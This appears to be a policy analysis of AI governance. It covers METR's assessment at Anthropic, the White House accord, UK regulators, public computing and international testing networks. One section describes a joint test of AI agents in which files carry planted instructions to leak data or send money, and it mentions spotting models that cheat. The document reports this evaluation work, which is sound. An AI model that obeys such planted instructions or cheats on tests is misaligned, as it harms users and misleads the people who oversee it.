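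METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Both figures are very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to three times the earlier one. Even so, no outsider could have produced such an estimate from public information.

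However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for business, since speeding up other developers could add to the dangers of rapid progress. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

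Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. Pip White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, agreeing that some material should stay private but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

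Byrne's distinction matters because Anthropic's reason for hiding the evidence from competitors does not obviously apply to a committee that agrees to keep it secret, though its members and staff could leak it. A bank normally cannot withhold records from its regulator on the grounds that other banks would like to see them. The agreement with METR has let a private nonprofit see evidence about a risk to the public that an elected committee has not seen.

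### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies pledged to set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. "Morally binding" presumably means that a company that breaks its pledge risks its reputation but won't be fined.

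The government set deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors should apply.

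The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by involving company boards and setting a deadline, but it uses "auditor" loosely. In Anthropic's description, the companies promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard, while an evaluator tests what a model can do, so a company could hire an accounting firm to confirm that it has a safety committee and never let an outsider test its most capable model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to companies as "police yourselves".

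### One dangerous finding under four arrangements

What happens between the dangerous finding in April and the March model's planned release in May depends on who made the discovery.

If an employee's test suggests that a model helps beginners, the employee reports the result to the company's safety team. The company's policy forbids releasing a model that "significantly helps" a beginner, so executives must decide what "significantly" means. The executives point out that in a real laboratory trial, beginners with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it. The company publishes the weights, and nobody outside it hears about the test, even though the employee did their job and the executives followed the policy.

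A government testing institute would send its result to both the company and ministers, but the institute and the company would each treat the other as responsible for stopping the release. The institute's job is to advise, so it would regard the release as the company's decision. The company would assume that officials would have objected more forcefully if the danger were serious, and might even truthfully tell customers that the government had tested the model.

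A private auditor might never be able to report the finding. The developer hired the firm to check whether it followed its own safety framework, which does not mention specialist tools. One of the auditors, a biologist, tries the tools out of curiosity and sees the danger, but the discovery is outside the scope of the contract, and a confidentiality clause forbids her to tell anyone else. The government body that supervises the firm inspects its methods once a year, and by the next inspection people have had copies of the weights for months.

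An embedded assessor would probably make the discovery first, perhaps during training. But under terms like Transluce's, the assessor could not publish results about a model that the company uses only internally. The report would go to a committee of the board, which might well stop the release. If it did not, the assessor could publish only after the launch in May, which would be too late. Even then, the company could fairly insist on removing the details, because they would help an attacker.

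In all four cases, a competent person found the danger in time, so better tests would not have helped. Nobody broke a rule, but nobody had a duty to tell a particular official within a few days, and no official had a duty to decide whether the release could go ahead. A rule creating these duties would be fairly cheap, but it would need an exception to confidentiality agreements and an official with the legal power to delay a release.

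### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would assign some of these duties. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit them to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. In her letter to Byrne, White described this wait as a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. The limit is meant to keep humans involved.

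Under the plan, companies could no longer choose whether to have outside assessors, and a government that learned of a serious danger could stop the work. The wait would also give assessors time to finish. METR needed 11 weeks (77 days) for its study of Anthropic, which is within the range Amodei suggested. But assessors could still discover a danger that nobody had a duty to act on, unless the law also specified who must receive their findings.

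David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). There are reasons to take the charge seriously. As critics of licensing argued in 2023, large developers can afford to comply more easily than start-ups. Anthropic has already worked with METR under an agreement it helped write, so a law based on that agreement would suit it better than its rivals. And if every company had to wait 60 to 90 days between models, the leading company could keep its lead more easily.

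The plan would also hurt Anthropic. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, a speed limit on AI-assisted development would slow the company considerably. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support alone doesn't show whether the leading companies share a genuine fear or an interest in keeping others out.

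Much of this would depend on the details. For example, a waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would slow the leading developer without protecting it from competitors. It also matters who chooses the assessors and who writes their tests. Congress could adopt the duties that Amodei proposes and leave both tasks to a public body, such as the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists wants. Under the voluntary accord that the administration prefers, companies choose their own assessors.

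## Existing regulators, public computing and the pursuit of benefits

Most people encounter AI in products, such as an app their hospital bought or a program that checks their benefit claim, and never deal with a frontier developer or an outside auditor. The faster diagnoses and higher productivity that ministers hoped for in 2023 depend on many such products working well, which also requires government capacity.

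When a company offers a hospital an AI tool that writes up doctors' notes, the hospital needs people who can find out whether note-taking slows its work down, compare the tool with the current method, and negotiate a contract that the hospital can leave. They also need to check the tool against privacy and equality law and teach doctors to catch its mistakes. Without these skills, the hospital may buy a useless tool or turn down a good one.

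### Britain's March 2023 plan

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, ministers set out how Britain would regulate AI in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper. They decided against a new AI regulator and asked existing ones, such as those for finance and communications, to apply five principles in their own fields:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** a system should work reliably, and someone should keep checking its risks.
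- **Transparency and explainability:** regulators and users should have enough information about how a system works.
- **Fairness:** a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who is responsible for a system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a statutory duty to consider them, but only later and only if the voluntary version didn't work well enough. A team inside government would watch for risks that crossed several regulators' fields or that no regulator covered.

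The main argument for this plan was that risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot can do much more harm giving medical advice than summarising an article, and a health regulator knows more about medical advice than a general AI regulator would. Ministers also feared that new laws would slow useful products.

The white paper acknowledged that the plan had a gap, because large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". The government still thought it premature to act on them, but suggested that developers might one day have to report models above a certain size. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) also found significant gaps in the wider network of laws and regulators, and made 18 recommendations for closing them.

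### A medical chatbot and its regulators

A hypothetical British company builds a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. It rents the underlying model from a frontier developer through an API and adds its own instructions and medical references.

Because the company sells the chatbot for a medical purpose, it probably counts as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees these, and an approved outside body has to review all but the lowest-risk ones before sale. Other regulators have an interest too:

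| Regulator | What it can examine | What it cannot easily see or do |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | The chatbot's stated purpose, the clinical evidence and reports of harm | How the developer trained the model, or changes it does not announce |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Any use of personal data, including in training | Whether the medical advice is correct |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination by whoever provides the service | Refuse approval before the launch |

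The company tests the chatbot on 500 descriptions of emergencies, and the chatbot recognises 490 of them. Reviewers can ask who wrote the descriptions, whether they include children and people with poor English, and what happened in the ten failures. These questions let reviewers scrutinise the test closely without knowing how the model works internally.

Three months later the frontier developer updates the model to make it faster. On the same test, the chatbot would now miss 30 emergencies instead of ten. Its name, appearance and paperwork are unchanged. The MHRA learns of the problem only if the company repeats the test and reports the result, or if patients come to harm. The agency can press the company to retest after every update, but a small company may not be able to make a frontier developer warn it about updates or keep the old version running.

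The update might also affect a tutoring app and a benefits adviser built on the same model. Each regulator would see a few odd complaints about one product, and perhaps nobody would connect them.

Of the three regulators in the table, the ICO has the clearest authority over the model itself. William Malcolm, one of its directors, told a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February that the ICO's remit extends from training a model to the app on a phone (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). He added that people can have a right to the deletion of their data, but a model cannot delete what it has learned, so the ICO has to decide which filters and safeguards are an adequate substitute.

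If the chatbot harms someone, the British company may have to pay even if the fault lies in the rented model. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* concluded that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. The 2023 white paper had acknowledged that misplaced liability could discourage businesses from adopting AI, but said it was too soon to change the rules.

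Health care is one of the better-regulated fields. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, contrasted it with social security at the February hearing. She said the tax authority had used AI to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases the people had not left for good. Some might have come home across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. The error was in the travel data, so even a thorough test of the software might have missed it.

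### What regulators lacked

The government knew before 2023 that its regulators were unprepared, because it had commissioned a study, the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022). Researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and found that the regulators lacked knowledge and money, coordinated too little, and struggled to attract and keep skilled people. The study recommended a shared hub, run by an independent body, that would train staff, build common tools and lend experts to any regulator that needed them. Borrowing experts would have suited small regulators, which cannot keep a specialist busy all year.

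The white paper described similar gaps at many regulators and asked whether a pooled team would help. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to develop regulators' AI skills and tools. It also gave key regulators until 30 April to describe their current capability and needs, according to the UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024).

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), MPs calculated that if the 14 regulators that had to publish plans shared the £10 million equally, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. This comparison is less useful than knowing what the money would buy, since a regulator does not need to be as rich as the companies it oversees. Each share comes to about £714,000, enough to employ four specialists for one year at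 UK AISI's top rate, including pensions. That might be enough for a small regulator, but not for one that has to investigate large companies for years. The AI Standards Hub also thought regulators would need more.

The committee also wanted the government to publish an analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers, and to let a central steering committee direct regulators whose responsibilities overlapped. It suggested that an industry levy could pay for some of the work.

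By 2026 the regulators' resources differed widely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the February hearing that it had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut over ten years. The gap probably exists partly because Ofcom collects fees from the companies it regulates, although the Treasury caps its spending. The EHRC has no comparable industry to charge, because its remit covers all kinds of employers and public services.

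The ICO was gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. But neither it nor the EHRC could stop a new AI product from going on sale, and Ofcom said that some chatbots were not clearly covered by its online safety powers. At an earlier hearing, in October 2025, a witness said that education regulators have no explicit responsibility for technology in schools, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* found that regulators outside the main digital group had been slower to respond to AI.

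MPs were concerned about the oversight of AI even in finance, which has one of the better-equipped regulators. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee published a report on whether financial regulators were doing enough about AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the inquiry revealed significant risks to consumers and financial stability.

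### Sandboxes

When a company tests a product in a regulatory sandbox, the supervising regulator often relaxes some rules. The company learns what the law requires before it has spent too much on the wrong design, and the regulator learns how the technology works and which rules needlessly hinder it.

The white paper reported that a sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had worked with more than 800 businesses and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster on average. This could mean that the time to market fell by 40% or that the speed rose by 40%. A product that would otherwise take 12 months would take a little over seven in the first case and about eight and a half in the second. The FCA also chose which companies to admit, and stronger companies might have been faster without the sandbox. Speed is also an incomplete measure of success, because a product can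 reach the market sooner and still be bad for customers.

Ministers planned a new sandbox for AI in which several regulators would work together, starting with one industry. They preferred to offer tailored advice first and supervised trials later. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the competition authority, began a year-long pilot of an advice service in 2024. The same year, the MHRA opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI.

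A sandbox could help the company with the medical chatbot, since regulators and developers could work out in advance how to handle updates to the model. But each product takes many hours of expert time, so a regulator short of specialists can admit only a few companies. No estimate like the FCA's seems to exist for the newer schemes, and none of these figures shows whether patients or consumers were better off.

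### Government as a buyer and user

Governments spend a great deal on technology, so they can set conditions for suppliers that no law requires. A health service could refuse to buy a medical chatbot unless the company promised to retest it after each update, but it would need purchasing staff who know what to ask for. In October 2023, the British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* warned that the public sector would need more expertise to get value from AI, especially when it bought systems from outside companies.

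Britain also began building its own tools. In November 2023 the government created the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of 30 technical experts who would develop AI for departments, and it soon planned to expand the team to 70. The National Audit Office (NAO), which checks public spending, put the cost at £101 million over five years. A team like this saves money if it builds tools for much less than a supplier would charge, and its engineers can also tell other departments when a sales pitch is unrealistic. But the NAO found that the government's draft strategy for adopting AI did not say which department was in charge, where the money would come from or how to measure success.

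In a three-month trial in late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a benefit, because people are poor judges of how much time they save, and time saved on emails does not necessarily produce a better service. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of its own Copilot trial found no strong evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive.

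*Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found no clear plan for achieving the government's digital ambitions. Departments did not record their digital spending well enough for ministers to make informed decisions. The committee cited a supposed saving of £45 billion a year as an example of hype that confused and demoralised civil servants. It also warned that the public sector depended on a few suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. A department that cannot leave its supplier is unlikely to get better terms, however skilled its buyers are.

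Smaller tools may be easier to judge. In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presented Justice Transcribe, an AI transcription tool for probation officers, as an example of the opportunities for public services. An auditor can time how long officers spend on their notes before and after they get a tool like this and check a sample for mistakes, neither of which is possible with a £45 billion forecast.

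### Public research computers

Few universities can afford the computing needed to train and study AI. If only companies have it, they decide which questions researchers study, and they have little reason to study rare diseases or the faults of their own products. In March 2023 the British government announced £900 million for a national AI Research Resource and an "exascale" supercomputer, which can perform at least 10^18 operations per second.

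The best-known result is Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol that became fully available in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each of which can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format developers commonly use for training. The theoretical maximum is therefore:

5,448 × 10^15 ≈ 5.4 × 10^18 operations per second

Running at a realistic 40% of that maximum speed, the whole machine could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier computing example, which needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations, in about 34 days. Training a model at the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would take about a year and a half, during which nobody else could use the machine. Its maximum speed is about one-twentieth of the threshold for reporting a computing cluster under Biden's executive order.

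Isambard-AI is thus large enough for scientists to train specialised models, study how models work and examine models whose weights are public, but it was never large enough for Britain to compete with the leading developers. Leaving frontier models to those developers may be a sensible division of labour, but a country that relies on renting them for its public services still has the same problems as the chatbot company.

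In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved the other part of the plan, an exascale machine in Edinburgh, because its predecessor had not budgeted for it. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer there. Researchers can easily measure how fast these machines run, but no one seems to have measured yet how much research happened only because of them.

### Skills

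The white paper listed £117 million of existing funding for hundreds of new AI PhDs and £8 million for a network to attract talent from abroad. PhDs help universities, developers and perhaps UK AISI, but doctors who have to question a chatbot's advice and officials who write contracts need a different kind of training.

The DRCF surveyed organisations about what stops them from adopting AI. *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* reports that about 29% of respondents cited the technical skills needed to build or adapt systems as a main hurdle. The smallest firms were more cautious and knew less about how to oversee the AI they developed or bought. They are also the least likely to have a lawyer or engineer who could help.

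These figures describe a need and some spending, but they do not show whether training has made anyone better at using AI. A government could find out by training some offices a few months before others and comparing their work. This would be cheap because most training programmes reach people in stages anyway.

### Did frontier risks crowd out everything else?

Many people objected in 2023 that the Bletchley summit focused on the wrong dangers. At the British Academy's roundtable with officials before the summit, participants warned that emphasising speculative, long-term risks could make the public think nobody was dealing with present ones. They also wanted the government to ask people which benefits they cared about, such as better social housing. Seger (2024) pointed out in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* that commercial models well behind the frontier were already causing harm when organisations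 used them to set insurance premiums or decide parole.

The criticism continued under Labour. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had said its planned AI bill was aimed at "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to UK Parliament's transcript. The witness expected such a bill to do little about the effects of systems like ChatGPT.

Supporters of the frontier work can reply that the same expertise serves both purposes. An engineer who knows how to test a model for dangerous biology can also test whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in broken English. A government that understands frontier models will also be a better buyer of AI and will know sooner which products will soon be possible. Ministers promised the AI Safety Institute priority access to the new research computers, so some of the equipment also served both purposes.

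This reply is right about many of the skills, but skilled people in one part of government help a regulator elsewhere only if they spend time on its problems. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so an equality regulator could not expect much help from it. Some present harms also require different knowledge. Finding the child benefit errors required an understanding of travel records, and expertise in jailbreaks would not have helped.

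The division of money and staff supports the critics on some points:

| Recipient | Money | Technical staff | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier taskforce, now UK AISI | £100 million at first; £66 million a year in 2026 | More than 100 | Testing and studying frontier models |
| Fund for regulators | £10 million | Not specified | AI skills and tools |
| EHRC | £17.1 million a year for all its work | Not specified | Equality and human rights |
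| i.AI | £101 million over five years | 30, with plans for 70 | AI tools for government |
| Research computers | £900 million announced | Not specified | Research |

The frontier team's initial budget was ten times the regulators' fund. Its current annual budget is almost four times the EHRC's entire annual budget, and the extra £120 million the government promised for AI security in October 2026 would fund the EHRC for seven years. Regulators would surely have received more if ministers had valued the two kinds of work equally.

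Ministers announced nine times as much for research computers as for the taskforce, and in 2024 they set aside £4.2 billion for projects to make public services more productive, some of which used AI. These figures do not support the claim that public benefits lost out. Most of the money went to frontier safety and adoption, and little went to the regulators who deal with everyday harms.

Attention to frontier risks also probably did not cause this shortage. The EHRC's budget had been frozen for 11 years before the taskforce existed, and the Turing study described poorly resourced regulators in 2022, when few ministers had heard of frontier AI. Closing UK AISI would not have sent its money to the EHRC. A fairer complaint is that the government built a technical team quickly in 2023 but did not do the same for regulators. It could still do so fairly cheaply, since a shared team of 30 specialists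 paid at UK AISI's top rate would cost about £5 million a year, plus computing.

MPs on the science committee concluded in 2024 that policy should mainly address AI's present effects without ignoring existential risk. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* argued that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and that incidents with frontier models had already damaged that trust. By that reasoning, frontier safety is partly a way to secure AI's benefits. But testing AI for biological weapons risks will not increase the trust of people who learn that a faulty system stopped their child benefit.

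The human rights committee wanted a larger change to the 2023 plan. It found that the many regulators still had no single body to coordinate them, and it called for an AI law and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that systems with a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, while shopping tools and simple office tasks would face lighter rules. A new regulator could give small bodies like the EHRC a source of expertise, but it would recruit from the same few specialists as UK AISI and Ofcom. The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

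## Sharing capacity between countries

Britain's regulators can consult a national testing institute, UK AISI, and Google DeepMind is based in London. Most countries have no frontier developer and no comparable institute, but new models reach their citizens just as quickly. When the developer in the March example publishes its weights in May, people in Lagos or Lima can download them as easily as people in London.

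Governments of countries with small markets rarely see a model before its release, because developers give early access to a handful of institutes they already know. These governments also have few specialists who could use such access. They have little leverage, since a developer can leave a small market at little cost, and a national ban would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. According to the UK government's summary of the Bletchley summit, participants noted that developing countries might lack the technology to build AI but that its use would still affect them significantly. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa, less than the £100 million Britain had given its own taskforce.

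Countries can gain leverage by acting together. The EU's 27 members let one office question developers for all of them, and few companies would abandon such a large market to avoid its rules. Most other groups of countries have neither common laws nor a common regulator, so they mostly share knowledge.

### What countries can share

A scientific assessment is the easiest to share, because it draws on published research and one group of experts can write it for every government. Sharing test methods and software can save other institutes thousands of hours of work, but sharing them widely makes developers more likely to train on the test questions. In a joint test, several institutes run the same tasks and compare results, which helps them see whether a difference comes from the model or the testers.

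Staff exchanges pass on skills that are hard to write down, such as noticing in a long record that a model has cheated. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to explore such exchanges. Shorter meetings are more common. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* that the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 people.

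Warnings are the most urgent thing to share and probably the hardest. If British testers confirm in April that the March model can correct a beginner's experiments, a health ministry elsewhere could use the weeks before May to alert its laboratories. But the testers may have promised the developer confidentiality, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

### A common scientific report

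All the countries at Bletchley supported a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already advised its taskforce, to chair the group of academics who would write it. An international panel would advise them. In its record of the summit's second day, the UK government asked countries to nominate panel members, so even a government with no AI institute could comment on the evidence.

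An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in early 2025. The series is now called the International AI Safety Report, and its latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Belfield expected some of this work to move to the United Nations, and the UN has since set up a scientific panel of its own. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) write in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that the panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, the month of the first UN-backed Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Producing two expert reports on similar questions duplicates some work, but the UN version may carry more weight with countries that had no part in the summits, and governments can learn from any disagreement between the two.

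A report of this kind gives a minister without technical staff an evidence summary that no single company or government controls. The minister will learn little from it about a model released last month. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow almost sixfold between one annual edition and the next.

### The network of institutes

Governments agreed at Seoul to form a network of testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Kenya is the only African member and no Latin American country belongs, so the network leaves out most of the countries with the least capacity.

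Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members work towards common standards, especially for companies' safety frameworks, and decide what kinds of information to share. The network has since made more visible progress on testing methods than on either of these.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Members also have national aims. In February 2026 NIST, the American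 institute's parent agency, wrote of the need to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* nonetheless lists eight points on which members agreed. For example, testers should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much to reveal about a test when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

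The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. The guidance covers automated tests of language models, in which a computer scores each answer without direct human judgement. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance should help outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. A country with a small team could use it to avoid basic mistakes, but it would help less with expert red-teaming or laboratory work, which the biologist in the March example needed.

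Some members cooperate in pairs. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described three years of testing in partnership with industry and bodies such as the institute's American counterpart.

### A joint test of AI agents

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the first, it tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to learn how to make such tools work together. The third and largest examined AI agents, and its list of participants included every member except the United States.

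In the third exercise, Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of cyber abilities. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the participants did not name the models because the main aim was to improve testing methods.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks for the first part, half on leaks and half on fraud. Most came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. These translations made up most of the roughly 1,500 tasks in the exercise. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or messages.

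There were three kinds of task:

- A user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent passed if it refused.
- A user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction.
- A harmless request carried a hidden risk, such as a file of posts to publish in which one contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked what to do.

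Two models acted as agents, two others judged the results, and human speakers of each language checked them. The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall, although they did worse in English in some categories. The larger model's best result in any language was about 57%, and the smaller one's was about 35%. In the best combinations of model and risk, agents passed 60–70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested only conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

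These figures overstate how often the agents did something dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, could not operate its tools. A pass rate of 40% on 158 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

The accuracy of the judging models matters more for countries with few testers. One model disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the humans, so a government that relied on automated scoring would tend to get results that looked too good. Native speakers can catch these errors, so a country without a frontier developer can contribute reviewers that a richer institute may lack.

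In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same tasks while varying the settings. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Such findings date quickly, since UK AISI later found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The participants found that faults in the test computers had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, although a more capable model could probably have worked around the faults. Reviewers from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU's AI Office analysed the records, so they had a better chance of noticing such faults than one institute working alone.

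### How 24 countries compare

In November 2026 Qiao and colleagues published an assessment of how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Qiao Qian works at Renmin University of China, Zeng Yi at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included European safety researchers and staff of Chinese AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu.

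The 24 countries include the United States, China and Britain. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are poorer. The researchers used public information, mainly laws and official websites, to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not give any country an overall score or rank.

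| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements | Minimum evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards, participation in the international standards committee, and one supporting arrangement such as certification |
| Red-teaming and safety auditing | Fewer than 40% | Published tests of whole systems, plus either published red-team results or official guidance and a procedure for assessment before release |
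| Cross-border warnings and exercises | Fewer than 30% | A multinational exercise involving AI, plus a sharing agreement or joint notice |
| Incident reporting | About one-quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling an incident since 2024 |
| Controls on deployment | About one-fifth | Legal or official requirements, a way to suspend a system, and a case since 2024 in which an authority intervened |

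With 24 countries, "about one-quarter" means roughly six. The results suggest that governments find it easier to adopt standards and join international bodies than to test systems or respond when something goes wrong, but the tiers exaggerate the difference. A country can do well on standards with documents and memberships, even if it copied the standards from an international body. It can do well on incident reporting only if it has handled an incident, however good its reporting law is.

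Reliance on public information causes other errors. The researchers recorded "no" when they found no evidence in their sources, so a government that keeps its tests secret may look less prepared than one that publishes them. The red-teaming indicator also counts tests published by companies. A country can therefore get credit for its developers' work even if no official could repeat it. The researchers warn against applying the results to countries outside the sample. The poorest group contains three countries, so one country's result makes up a third of the group's total.

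The assessment is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for measuring how well a government would cope with a dangerous model. It gives little information about most of the countries with the greatest need for help, including Kenya, which is in the network but not in the sample.

### Relying on another country's tests

If all ten members of the network built an institute as large as Britain's, they would together spend about £660 million a year, much of it on similar tests. Belfield suggests that they specialise instead. For example, one institute could study the internal workings of models while another tests how much models help people with biology. Developers would also benefit, since each would otherwise have to arrange secure access and answer the same questions many times.

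Countries that share a test result also share its mistakes. Suppose an institute has a 30% chance of missing the danger in the March model. If three countries rely on its test, there is a 30% chance that all three miss the danger. If each runs its own test and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%. False alarms would be more common with three tests, and institutes that use the same tasks may all forget to connect the same specialist tool. Still, a second test designed separately by other people is valuable when the danger is severe.

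Countries that rely on another government's tests are exposed to its politics. American officials reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in June 2026, and the commerce secretary had earlier presented CAISI's tests of Chinese models as proof of American dominance. The findings may well have been accurate, but a government choosing between American and Chinese models would have good reason to want a second opinion. Relying on Britain has risks too. When Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI in September 2026, any country that had planned to use the British results would also have had to do without them.

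Secrecy makes it harder for governments to trust each other's findings. An institute might tell a friendly government that a model is dangerous without revealing the tasks that showed this, and ministers would then have to act on evidence their own advisers could not examine. Sharing the tasks would solve this problem but could also help an attacker.

Differences between laws limit how much one country can use another's work. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's, so European officials may need information about a model that Californian law does not cover. American biology tests would not have helped Italy's privacy regulator decide whether OpenAI was using personal data lawfully.

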